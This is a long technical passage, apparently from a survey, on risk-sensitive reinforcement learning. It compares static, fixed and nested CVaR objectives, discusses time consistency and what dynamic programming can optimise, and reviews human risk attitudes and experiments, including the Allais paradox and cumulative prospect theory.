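Mestres and colleagues, who worked with real robots, extended a 2025 method that could limit only expected cumulative costs and required unbiased estimates. They proved that, with high probability, any violation of the constraint during training stays within a bound. This bound depends on the bias of the estimates and shrinks as the number of runs per update grows. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation declines towards the bound.

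In their experiments, a humanoid robot learned to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone avoided moving obstacles. The experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the proof, including those on the number of runs and the size of each update, so the evidence for the robots' safety is empirical. The researchers also constrained expected costs, because learning tended to stall when they constrained the probability directly. In simulation, the method broke the safety limits much less often than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. On the squatting task, PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well when the researchers chose the right penalty. This penalty plays the same role as λ in the Mars landing, and its right value varied greatly between tasks.

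## Assessing risk once or at every step

In the toy problem of Defourny and colleagues, the best policy under a cap on the probability of failure gives the agent less than the required chance of success if it reaches state B. If the agent applies the requirement again at that point, it will reject its original plan. CVaR, percentiles and variance penalties can all cause this kind of conflict, so a planner has to choose when to assess risk as well as how.

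### Three ways to apply one measure

Let $G_t$ be the reward that the agent collects from step $t$ to the end of the run, so that $G_0$ is the return. With CVaR as the measure, there are three main options:

- A static objective applies CVaR once, at the start. The agent chooses the policy with the highest $\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(G_0)$ and follows it to the end.
- A fixed objective applies the static formula again at every step, always with the same α. In state $s$ at step $t$, the agent acts on whichever plan now has the highest $\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(G_t \mid s_t = s)$.
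- A nested objective applies CVaR at every step to the value of the next state, which is itself a CVaR:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\,\bigr], \qquad V_H(s) = 0.$$

For two steps with rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$, the static value is $\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(r_0 + r_1)$ and the nested value is $\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(r_0 + \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(r_1 \mid s_1)\bigr)$. For each $s_1$, the inner CVaR reduces the possible values of $r_1$ to one number, which is added to $r_0$ before the outer CVaR is taken.

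*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) points out that all three objectives equal the mean at α = 1 and approach the worst case as α goes to 0. At values in between, they can recommend different actions. The planner of Mirzanejad and colleagues refused every bet in the betting game because it used a fixed objective in its first step.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway

Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent's situation depends on a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, the agent receives 100. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that yields 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

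1. At the start, the worst half of runs consists of exactly those that come up tails. If the agent plans to gamble, their average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it plans to take the sure 0, their average is 0. The gamble is better.
2. After tails, the agent can no longer win 100. The worst half of the gamble now consists of the 30% chance of −20 and another 20% in which it pays 10, so its CVaR is (0.3 × (−20) + 0.2 × 10)/0.5 = −8. The sure 0 is better.

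The agent has learned nothing about the gamble in the meantime. At the start, the runs with heads made up the better half of the distribution, so every result of the gamble counted equally. Once heads is impossible, the gamble's own good results make up the better half, so its results no longer count equally.

A static agent gambles as planned. After tails, it acts as if its level had changed from 0.5 to 1, which means maximising the mean. A fixed agent plans to gamble but then takes the sure 0 instead. A nested agent works backwards, so it gives tails a value of 0 and never plans to gamble.

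Changing plans can lose the fixed agent money whether the toss lands heads or tails. Suppose it will get the sure 0 after tails unless it pays 0.5 before the toss to have the gamble instead. It pays, because this raises its CVaR from 0 to 0.5. After tails, it pays another 5 to switch back to the sure 0, because −5 is better than −8. It ends with 99.5 after heads and −5.5 after tails, when it could have had 100 and 0 by refusing both trades. Osogami and Morimura proved that an agent in an MDP can be certain to incur a larger total cost by following the latest optimal policy in every state than by following another policy.

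### What nesting buys

A nested agent avoids such losses because the value it assigns to a future state is the value it will maximise when it gets there. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) state the underlying property, time consistency, in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*. If two plans bring the same reward now, and one is at least as good as the other in every possible next state, a time-consistent measure ranks that plan at least as high now.

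Static CVaR violates this condition in the coin example. After heads, taking the sure 0 is as good as gambling, and after tails it is better, but at the start it ranks lower than gambling. Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a theorem that every time-consistent measure satisfying three mild conditions must be nested, with each step's one-step measure applied inside the previous step's.

This property concerns evaluations, and Gagne and Dayan distinguish it from consistency of choices. A static agent's choices are consistent if it carries out its original plan, but to do that it has to remember something, such as its adjusted level or the target it set at the start.

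An agent with a nested objective needs to know only its state and the time. In *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Andrzej Ruszczyński derived Bellman equations for nested objectives, both for a fixed number of steps and for discounted problems with no final step, and gave versions of value iteration and policy iteration for the discounted case. To compute CVaR at each step, the planner sorts the possible next states by value and averages the lowest α share by probability, which takes little more work than computing a mean.

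### How caution compounds

The drawback of nesting is that, at every step, the agent takes the tail of values that were themselves computed from tails. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes a favourable game in which each round pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Rounds | Mean | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
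|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | −4 |
| 10 | 8 | 4.3 | −10 |

Under the static objective, more rounds make the game more attractive, because a long series of losses is very unlikely. The nested value is calculated as if every round were a loss, which has a probability of one in ten billion over ten rounds. The nested value falls with each extra round if α is below 0.2 and rises if α is above 0.2.

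The worst-case reading of CVaR, in which an opponent changes the probabilities, explains the pattern. With static CVaR at α = 0.1, the opponent can make any run up to ten times as likely. With nested CVaR at the same level, it can multiply the probability of a bad transition by up to ten at every step, so a run of four bad transitions can become up to 10,000 times as likely.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* has an example in which this leads to a bad choice. The agent can accept a sure loss of 4. Otherwise, it has a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a 10% chance of entering a riskier state. If it acts safely in that state, it loses 5 if three further events, each with probability 0.1, all occur, and its return is 0 otherwise. The loss of 5 therefore has an overall probability of one in 10,000, and the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is −0.005. But Gagne and Dayan find that the nested agent prefers the sure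 loss of 4, because each step of the nested calculation passes the −5 back unchanged.

Nested values also depend on how the modeller divides time into steps. In the running example, the protected plan returns −110 with probability 0.01. Suppose an alarm occurs with probability 0.1 and then leads to this disaster with probability 0.1. The return distribution is unchanged, so static CVaR at α = 0.1 is still 7. But the nested value is −110, because disaster makes up the worst tenth of outcomes after an alarm, and alarms make up the worst tenth of outcomes at the start. If the unprotected plan's disaster happens in a single step, its nested value is −100, so an agent that maximizes the nested value skips the protection.

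A nested value has no simple meaning that a user could check against past returns. Static CVaR, for example, can be the average return over the worst tenth of runs. Nested CVaR instead averages over the worst tenth of next states, each valued in the same way, and it can differ between two models with identical returns.

### A 5% hazard treated as 50%

Nesting can also make an agent look impatient. Gagne and Dayan describe an agent that receives a reward of 1 if it survives a series of steps, with a 5% chance of dying at each one. At α = 0.1, death makes up half of the worst 10% of outcomes at each step, so the nested agent acts as though the chance of dying were 50%. The reward is therefore worth 0.5 from one step away, 0.25 from two and 0.125 from three. When α is greater than $h$, a nested agent facing a hazard of $h$ per step acts like a risk-neutral agent facing a hazard of $h/\alpha$.

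The static value of the same reward falls even faster. Over three steps, the chance of dying is 14%, so at α = 0.1 the worst tenth of runs all end in death and the static value is zero. At α = 0.3, the static value from three steps away is 0.52 and the nested value is 0.58. Nesting therefore doesn't always lower the value of a plan. It lowers the value sharply when good rounds could make up for bad ones, as in the repeated game, but here no later step can make up for a death.

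Nested objectives are also difficult to learn from samples, because the agent has to estimate a tail at every step. Ruszczyński and Zhang make this easier by having the agent sample small batches of $N$ possible next states instead and average the value of the worst state in each batch. With $N = 2$, a 5% hazard counts as 9.75%, a much milder distortion than CVaR at α = 0.1. Their upper bound on the learner's regret still contains the factor $N^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With two states per batch and ten steps, that factor is 512. Because this is only an upper bound, a better method might avoid some of this growth.

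### Routes round a lava pit

The three objectives lead to visibly different behaviour in simulated navigation. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and heads for a goal on the right. There is a lava pit along the bottom row, and any move can go wrong. Gagne and Dayan compared the routes at the same α:

- The nested agent climbs straight to the top of the grid, crosses there and comes down at the end.
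- The static agent takes a riskier route at first, then keeps further from the pit towards the end.
- The fixed agent is less cautious than the nested one, and it doesn't become more cautious as it nears the goal.

In the grid from *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, the agent starts in the top left corner. It gains 3 if it reaches the goal by leaving on the right, loses 2 if it quits by leaving on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Moving right is twice as likely to knock it down a row as moving left. At α = 0.18, the nested agent quits immediately. The fixed agent heads for the goal but turns back if it is knocked down. The static agent heads for the goal from every square, even in the bottom row, although it would quit if it started there with the same α.

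So the static agent becomes more cautious after good luck in the first grid and stays bold after bad luck in the second, because its level adjusts along the way. Runs that have safely passed the pit mostly lie outside the worst α share, so only the few that still end badly matter, and the level falls. Runs that have slipped towards the lava mostly lie inside the worst share, so nearly all their outcomes matter, and the level rises towards 1, where the agent maximises the mean outcome.

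In both papers, Gagne and Dayan computed the static policies with Chow and colleagues' method, which Hau and colleagues later showed can miss the best policy. The exact static routes are uncertain as a result, but the direction in which the level adjusts doesn't depend on that method.

### What plain dynamic programming can optimise

Expectation and exponential utility never lead to these conflicts. Entropic risk has the same value whether a planner applies it once to the return or nests it at every step. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that almost no other objective has this advantage.

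A planner can work backwards through the original states, storing the full distribution of future reward for each state and choosing the action whose distribution scores highest. An objective is continuous if its value changes only slightly when the distribution changes slightly. For problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous objectives this procedure optimises in every MDP are expectation, exponential utility and rules that rank distributions in the same way as one of these.

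The proof has four steps:

1. The objective must satisfy independence. If distribution A scores higher than B, then mixing each of them with the same third distribution must not reverse the order. Otherwise, a chance event before the choice makes the backward planner choose wrongly. The coin example is such a case, with the sure 100 as the third distribution.
2. Adding the same amount to every outcome of A and B must not reverse their order either. Otherwise, a reward collected before the choice makes the planner choose wrongly.
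3. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous objective that satisfies independence ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function $f$.
4. Let $\varphi(h)$ be the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of 0 or $h$. By step 2, the two must remain equally good after any amount $x$ is added to both:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[f(x) + f(x+h)\bigr] = f\bigl(x + \varphi(h)\bigr).$$

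Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives $f''(x) = 4\varphi''(0)\,f'(x)$. Since $4\varphi''(0)$ is a constant, $f$ must be a straight line or an exponential.

CVaR passes the second test but fails independence. A power utility satisfies independence but fails the second test, because the agent's attitude to a gamble changes with its wealth. The theorem does not cover percentiles, which aren't continuous, but Marthe and colleagues note that percentiles also fail independence. The worst case isn't continuous either, so its backward recursion does not contradict the theorem. The theorem also does not cover nested CVaR, because its value is not a function of the return distribution.

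The result was disappointing for distributional reinforcement learning, in which agents learn whole distributions of returns, because storing the distribution doesn't enlarge the set of objectives that a backward planner can optimise exactly. Storing it does help a planner evaluate a given policy approximately, and Marthe and colleagues bound the error when the planner stores each distribution as a limited number of values.

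In 2008, Defourny and colleagues concluded more generally from their toy problem that a planner working backwards, which they call a Bellman agent, can optimise little beyond expected utilities, even when the state includes the reward so far. Such a planner cannot make its choice in a state depend on how likely it is to reach that state, which CVaR and caps on failure probability require. For other requirements on the return, they recommend planning with a heuristic and then checking whether the policy meets them.

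### What a running total recovers

State augmentation avoids the second test in the proof, because the agent no longer has to ignore what it has collected. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines state augmentation with storing whole distributions. The agent tracks its stock, an initial amount plus all rewards so far. Without discounting, the method can optimise any expected utility of the final stock over a fixed number of steps, including the chance of reaching a target and the average distance from one.

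For CVaR, the stock serves the same purpose as the budget in Bäuerle and Ott's method, but with the opposite sign, and the planner again searches for the best starting value. In the coin example, an initial stock of −100 means that the agent still needs 100. Heads brings the stock to 0. After tails, the sure 0 leaves the agent 100 short, while the gamble leaves it 99 short on average, so it gambles as planned. The stock keeps the original target in place throughout the run. If the agent chose a new target after tails, it would take the sure 0.

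One trained agent can also pursue different goals. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong and used the initial stock to specify the score it should achieve. In their simpler example, an agent penalised for how far its stock is from zero collects three apples if it starts with a stock of −3 and two if it starts with −2.

The objective must still satisfy a slightly different form of independence. If one plan is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, it must also be at least as good when the starting state and stock are random. Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that without this condition, acting greedily can fail even when the planner already knows the best return distribution. Some objectives that are not expected utilities meet the condition when the number of steps is fixed. In those cases, the distributional method can solve problems that ordinary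 dynamic programming with stock cannot.

Discounted problems with no final step allow another kind of failure. Suppose an agent's objective is to maximise the chance that its return is above zero. At each step, it can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Discounting shrinks the reward but never to zero, so waiting one more step never lowers the chance of success. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting at every step waits forever and gets nothing. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule this out by requiring that small changes in the return distribution have proportionally small effects on the objective.

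### Whether inconsistency is a fault

The case against static CVaR is that the optimality of a decision should not depend on states that cannot happen in the future. Alexander Shapiro sets out this requirement in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multistage stochastic programming* (2009), and Defourny and colleagues object to objectives like static CVaR on the same grounds. In the coin example, a static agent accepts a 30% chance of losing 20 because of a prize of 100 that it has already failed to win, and a passenger or patient exposed to such a risk could reasonably object.

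Supporters of commitment can reply that the requirement applied to the whole run. If a user asks for the best average over the worst half of runs, the agent can achieve it only by gambling after tails. An agent that changes its mind gets an average of 0 instead of 1. Gagne and Dayan describe the static agent in the bottom row of their grid as taking risks for the sake of its "former self", since turning back would lower the CVaR it had at the start.

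How convincing this argument is depends on who bears the results. A company that runs the agent a thousand times will see about 500 heads and 500 tails. Even when one run comes up tails, the company still gets heads in others, so it has good reason to want the higher average across the worst half of its runs. Someone who plays once and has just seen tails has no such reason, because heads can no longer happen. The defence of choosing a landing site by lottery had the same weakness.

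The possibility of a certain loss counts against the fixed agent, which makes a plan and then pays to undo it. It doesn't help us choose between the static agent, which keeps the gamble, and the nested agent, which never buys it, because neither would make both trades.

Part of the disagreement is about what consistency means. One principle is that a policy designed at the start should not change later. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call this "rather vague" because it doesn't specify which criterion applies at the later stages. After tails, the static agent will want to keep its plan if its criterion is its shortfall from the original target, but will want to change it if its criterion is CVaR at the original α.

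A planner might want to judge plans at the start by their return distribution alone, to judge later choices by the same rule while ignoring outcomes that can no longer happen, and to carry out the original plan. Among continuous objectives, only expected utilities allow all three. With CVaR, the static agent's later choices depend on outcomes that can no longer happen, the fixed agent may abandon its original plan, and the nested agent doesn't judge plans by their return distribution alone. Nesting is defensible for one-off decisions with natural stages. Where the length of a step is a modelling convenience, as in most robotics, the nested agent's dependence on that length seems a worse defect than the static agent's sticking to an old plan.

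### Tasks that never end

All of this assumes that a run has a starting point from which a plan can be judged. A robot that works indefinitely in changing surroundings may have no useful starting point. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) argue that neither static nor nested objectives suit such an agent. A static objective over a finite period ignores everything after it, while one over an infinite period would require unlimited memory. They reject nested objectives because they think time consistency prevents new observations from changing the agent's view of which option is riskier.

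Time consistency is a weaker condition than the last argument implies. Under the condition Ruszczyński and Zhang state, an agent's view of a plan can change a great deal depending on the state the agent reaches. The condition only restricts how the agent's present ranking of plans relates to the rankings it expects to have later. If the environment changes in a way the model didn't include, the old nested values become unreliable, but so do values based on the mean.

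Rojas and Lee propose to optimise the long-run average of the risk of each step's reward, which the agent can estimate from a recent stretch of experience. They deliberately do not enforce time consistency. In one test, an agent chose between a state with the better average reward and a state with the better CVaR. It moved from the first to the second when they made it more risk-averse. In a second test, it kept finding the state with the better CVaR as the reward distributions changed.

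The objective is easy to interpret, but it measures the risk of single steps. Ten losses in a row count the same as ten spread over a year, although ten in a row are more likely to bankrupt the agent's owner. A penalty on the variance of each step's reward has the same limitation.

### Separating patience from caution

The survival example shows how easily attitudes to time and risk can be confused. A nested agent with α = 0.1 and a 5% hazard values a distant reward exactly as a risk-neutral agent with a discount factor of 0.5 does. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) lets the user set the two attitudes separately.

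They compare the usual exponential discounting with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+t)$. Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens out. Someone who discounts this way, with one-day steps, prefers \$1 today to \$1.10 tomorrow, but prefers \$1.10 in 366 days to \$1 in 365. If that person measures delays from the new date a year later, they will prefer to take the \$1 immediately, reversing their earlier preference much as the fixed agent did after tails.

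An agent in a small grid commits to one of six targets at increasing distances. Each target gives one of two equally likely rewards, except the fourth, which always gives 20. Moghimi and colleagues computed the best target for three levels of entropic risk aversion and two kinds of discounting.

| Attitude to risk | Exponential discounting (factor 0.8) | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Second target: 70 or 0 | First target: 40 or 0 |
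| β = 0.5 | Third target: 40 or 10 | Fifth target: 70 or 20 |
| β = 1.5 | Fourth target: 20 for certain | Sixth target: 40 or 30 |

Each of the six combinations leads to a different choice. Switching to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target, because near rewards lose value faster. It makes the two cautious agents choose more distant ones, because far rewards keep more of their value and the most distant targets have no very bad outcome.

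For problems with a known number of steps, Moghimi and colleagues extend the stock method to any discount function that never gives later rewards more weight than earlier ones. The policy depends on the state, the stock and the time. The agent keeps to its plan only because the discount weights are set at the start and not reset at later steps, so this is again the static answer. On Atari video games, this time-dependent method outperformed an earlier method for hyperbolic discounting that used the same rule at every time step.

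When there is no final step, Moghimi and colleagues switch after a chosen horizon to a risk-neutral policy with exponential discounting, much as Hau and colleagues did for entropic risk. They bound the loss from this switch for smooth utility functions. The utility function behind CVaR isn't smooth because it has a kink at the target, so risk can still affect the choices of an agent close to its target when very little is at stake.

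## What people's choices show about risk

Moldovan and Abbeel rejected several objectives because they led to policies that clashed with human intuition about risk. That intuition can mean the choices people actually make, which experiments can measure, or the choices they would defend after thinking them over. A planner that acts for other people should usually follow their considered judgment, which is harder to observe.

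Kirchler and colleagues found that people under time pressure avoid risk more when they stand to gain and take more risk when they stand to lose, in experiments reviewed in *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes* (2024). Practice also changes choices. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants made 75 decisions over five rounds. The share who chose consistently with maximising expected utility nearly doubled by the end, but only to 40%. Some departures from the theory are therefore mistakes that people correct without being told to.

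### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known departure in 1953. A draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions, can illustrate it.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because 10% and 11% seem about the same and 5 million is much more than 1 million. No utility function $u$ allows both choices. Preferring A to B means that

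$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and preferring D to C means the opposite. The two pairs differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, which is the same for both options in each pair. The usual choices therefore violate independence, which every expected utility satisfies.

The effect also occurs with smaller prizes. In a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 82% of participants preferred a sure 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

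People disagree about whether these choices are mistakes. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, at first chose as Allais had predicted, but after writing out the tickets as in the table, he decided that one of his choices had been an error. Allais thought the choices reasonable because certainty has a value of its own. When Paul Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments for both views in 1974, many kept their original choices. Some risk objectives also lead to the choices Allais predicted. For example, an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 and breaks ties by the mean prefers A to B and D to C.

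### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory (CPT), published in 1992, is the leading description of how people choose between gambles. It changes expected utility in three ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their present wealth. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. And people give too much weight to small probabilities of extreme outcomes. With $x$ measured from the reference point, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for a typical participant were

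$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\bigl(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\bigr)^{1/c}},$$

with $c = 0.61$ for gains and $c = 0.69$ for losses. The value of a gamble $X$ is

$$\sum_{x>0} v(x)\bigl[w^+(P(X \ge x)) - w^+(P(X > x))\bigr] + \sum_{x<0} v(x)\bigl[w^-(P(X \le x)) - w^-(P(X < x))\bigr].$$

The weights are calculated as in a distortion measure, except that gains and losses have separate curves and the probabilities on each side are accumulated from the most extreme outcome.

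This explains the choices between 2,400 and 2,500. Lowering the chance of winning from 100% to 99% reduces its weight from 1 to 0.91, while lowering it from 34% to 33% reduces the weight only from 0.339 to 0.334. But for Allais's millions, the same parameters favour B over A, so people's value scale must curve more sharply for such large sums.

The formula also leads to a fourfold pattern of caution and risk-taking:

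| Gamble | Mean | Sure amount judged equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 95% chance of winning 100 | 95 | 77 |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −8 |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −83 |

People with these values buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They accept a smaller certain gain over a larger likely one, but they gamble to avoid a likely loss.

In the running example, with a reference point of 0, the protected plan has a CPT value of 7.1 and the unprotected plan has −3.7. But if the user has come to expect a return of 30, the reference point becomes 30, and the protected plan's usual return feels like a loss. The protected plan's value falls to −23.3 and the unprotected plan's to −22.4, so the unprotected plan scores slightly higher, although neither return distribution has changed.

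### What a designer might copy

Of the patterns in people's choices, the extra weight on rare disasters is the most justified one to build into a planner, since models often understate such disasters. But the human weighting curve multiplies smaller probabilities by larger factors, without limit. The factor is 1.7 for a 10% chance of a loss, 4 for a 1% chance and about 72 for a one-in-a-million chance. CVaR also emphasizes the worst outcomes, but it never multiplies a probability by more than 1/α, so its user can set the limit by choosing α.

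Loss aversion is worth copying in an objective where a loss does real harm. A household that has committed its income to rent suffers more from losing 500 than it benefits from gaining 500. The objective can reflect this by penalizing shortfalls below a fixed threshold, which avoids using a reference point that changes with the user's mood or the wording of the question.

There is little reason for a planner to copy people's other attitudes to risk. Overweighting rare gains makes a planner pay 10 for a gamble worth 5 on average. A person may enjoy looking forward to the draw, but a warehouse robot doesn't. Risk-taking over losses is more dangerous, because it leads an agent to choose a 95% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 95, over a sure loss of 90.

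### Risk in series of decisions

These findings come mostly from single gambles with stated odds. In a sequential problem, people have to work out the distribution of the total themselves, and they may not try. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, asked 2,640 participants to act as a supplier who can promote a product to one of two customers. The promotion raises that customer's chance of buying, and the payoff depends on the total number of sales.

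Suppose two customers have an 80% and a 20% chance of buying, and a promotion to one of them raises that customer's chance by 10 percentage points. Promoting to either customer gives an average of 1.1 sales, but promoting to the likelier buyer gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.37. In such cases, Hong and colleagues' participants strongly preferred to promote to the likelier buyer. The preference was about half as strong, on a standardised scale, when participants were also shown the probabilities of zero, one and two sales. For choices made without this display, the best models used the customers' separate probabilities and did not calculate the distribution of total sales. A choice that seems to reflect an attitude to variance may therefore come from a simple rule about which customer to favour.

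To look for risk aversion, Gagne and Dayan fitted a model based on CVaR to existing data from the two-step task, a standard experiment on planning. In the task's usual form, a participant chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a different second stage, then chooses again and wins a reward or nothing. The reward probabilities drift over time. According to the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, the results showed that many participants were highly risk averse. Researchers using earlier models without risk had attributed some of this behaviour to slow learning or a tendency to repeat choices.

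This confusion may arise because CVaR can give different chances of reward the same value. For a reward of 1 with probability $p$, CVaR is $1 - (1-p)/\alpha$, or zero if that is negative. At α = 0.5, chances of 30% and 45% both have a value of zero. A risk-averse participant then has no reason to switch from the worse option to the better one, and looks stubborn for staying with it.

The task cannot show which form of CVaR people use. Each trial ends with one of two outcomes, so every monotone objective, including static CVaR, nested CVaR and the mean, favours the option with the higher chance of reward, apart from ties. Evidence of risk aversion has to come from how reliably participants choose the better option and how they respond to recent results, so it depends on the rest of the model. Gagne and Dayan note that the task was not designed to measure risk preferences or to distinguish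 ways of applying CVaR.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and colleagues, 2013) used a task with larger differences in risk. Thirty participants played a stockbroker for 80 rounds of three decisions, investing 0 to 3 euros each time. The size of the investment affected both the immediate result and the next state. Bold investments led to a path with an expected total of 90 (standard deviation 14.9), and cautious ones to a path with an expected total of −9.75 (standard deviation 6.9). Seventeen participants mostly took the bold path, six mostly took the cautious one, and seven showed no clear preference.

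To explain these choices, Shen and colleagues changed Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action and corrects it after every result. Their version applies a curve $u$ to the surprise, the difference between the result and the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\, u\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Bigr),$$

where η is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. Suppose bad surprises count double. For a coin toss that pays 0 or 10, the estimate then settles around 3.33, where the average correction is zero. The learner acts as if the chance of winning were one in three, although it has no explicit weighting of probabilities.

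On a score that penalises extra parameters, the model improved on ordinary Q-learning by 500 points, while a version that applied the curve to the reward improved on it by only 23. For most participants, the fitted curve implied caution about good surprises and risk-taking about bad ones, as in prospect theory. Participants played in a brain scanner. The surprises the model computed correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, and its action values correlated with activity there and in the insula. The values from ordinary Q-learning did not predict activity in any region.

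This is good evidence that people learn nonlinearly from surprises, but weaker evidence about their attitude to risk in the total. On the reported figures, the bold path would beat the cautious one in almost every round, so even a very cautious person who knew the odds would take it. The six participants on the cautious path may not have learned where it led, or may have judged each investment separately. The model applies its curve at every step, which makes its objective nested, but Shen and colleagues did not compare it with a static one.

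### Plans that people abandon

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2020) compared people's plans with what they later did. They offered 940 participants a series of up to 26 fair gambles, which participants could stop at any time. Over 80% of the stated plans were to continue after gains and stop after losses. On average, the planned limit on gains was 3.81 times the limit on losses.

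A plan to stop after falling behind turns a series of symmetrical gambles into a lopsided one. A player who bets 1 on each of up to three fair coin flips, and stops as soon as they are 1 behind, loses 1 with probability 5/8, wins 1 with probability 2/8 and wins 3 with probability 1/8. The mean is still zero, but the player has a small chance of a larger win, and people tend to overweight such small chances.

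Once they were playing, participants did the reverse, tending to stop after wins and continue after losses. Heimer and colleagues found the same reversal in records from about 190,000 traders at an online brokerage that requires a limit on gains and losses for every purchase. After losses, traders moved their loss limits further away, and after gains they often sold before reaching their gain limits. Traders may have changed their minds about the market, but participants in the laboratory knew that the gambles were fair.

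Neither form of CVaR accounts for this. Any plan for a series of fair gambles has a mean of zero, and CVaR never exceeds the mean, so an agent that maximises CVaR has no reason to start. A static CVaR agent can take more risk after losses, as these participants did, but it plans to do so from the beginning. Heimer and colleagues found that prospect theory fitted better. In that theory, the small chance of a large win makes the plan attractive, and after a loss people take risks to get back to where they started.

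Participants were more willing to start if they could commit to a plan, so some seem to have known that they would otherwise break it. This supports designers who want an agent to carry out its original policy. But participants were just as willing to start when the commitment was not binding, and most of them then deviated from the plan. Heimer and colleagues estimate that a typical person who wrongly expects to keep to the plan would be better off accepting a sure loss of 110% of the stake in a single gamble.

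An experiment can distinguish static from nested CVaR only if its task leads them to recommend different actions. Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, simulated a candidate task. The player earns money for each pump of a balloon and can cash out at any time, but loses everything if it bursts. They found that the static agent is more cautious than the nested one, because each pump the balloon survives lowers the static agent's CVaR level.

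With a 10% chance of bursting at each pump and α = 0.5, the static agent stops after three pumps, while the nested agent stops after four or five. A person who stops after four could be following either objective, because a static agent with α = 0.6 stops there too. To tell the objectives apart, an experimenter would have to compare the same person's choices across balloons that burst at different rates. Sui and colleagues planned to fit their models to human choices next.

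### Planning with prospect theory

A designer who wants an agent to choose as people do can have it maximise the CPT value of its return. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with a choice between two bets. The safe bet pays €20 with probability 0.95. The risky bet costs €5 and leaves the player €50 ahead with probability 0.51, level with probability 0.05 and €5 behind with probability 0.44. Most people choose the safe bet, although its mean is €19 and the risky bet's is €23.30.

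With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the safe bet has a cumulative prospect theory (CPT) value of 11.1 and the risky bet 9.4. Brihaye and colleagues get 10.2 for the risky bet, which is still lower. The weighting of probabilities hardly helps the safe bet, because it lowers the 95% chance of winning to 79%, although Brihaye and colleagues attribute the preference partly to it. Loss aversion and the curved value scale are enough to produce the choice together, but not separately.

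With two coupons, the policy with the highest CPT value takes one safe bet and one risky bet. A €20 win more than covers a €5 loss, so the chance of losing money overall falls from 44% for a single risky bet to 2.2% for the pair. Someone who judged each coupon separately would take the safe bet twice.

Brihaye and colleagues consider runs that earn a single payoff on reaching a target state. Their algorithm has two main steps:

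1. Compute every combination of outcome probabilities that some policy can achieve. These combinations form a shape with flat sides, which a planner can approximate in polynomial time.
2. Divide the space of probabilities into small cells and calculate the CPT value at one point in each cell that the shape touches. A finer division gives a more precise answer.

The computing time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but exponential in the number of different payoffs, so the method is practical for a large model with few possible payoffs. Evaluating a fixed policy takes only polynomial time.

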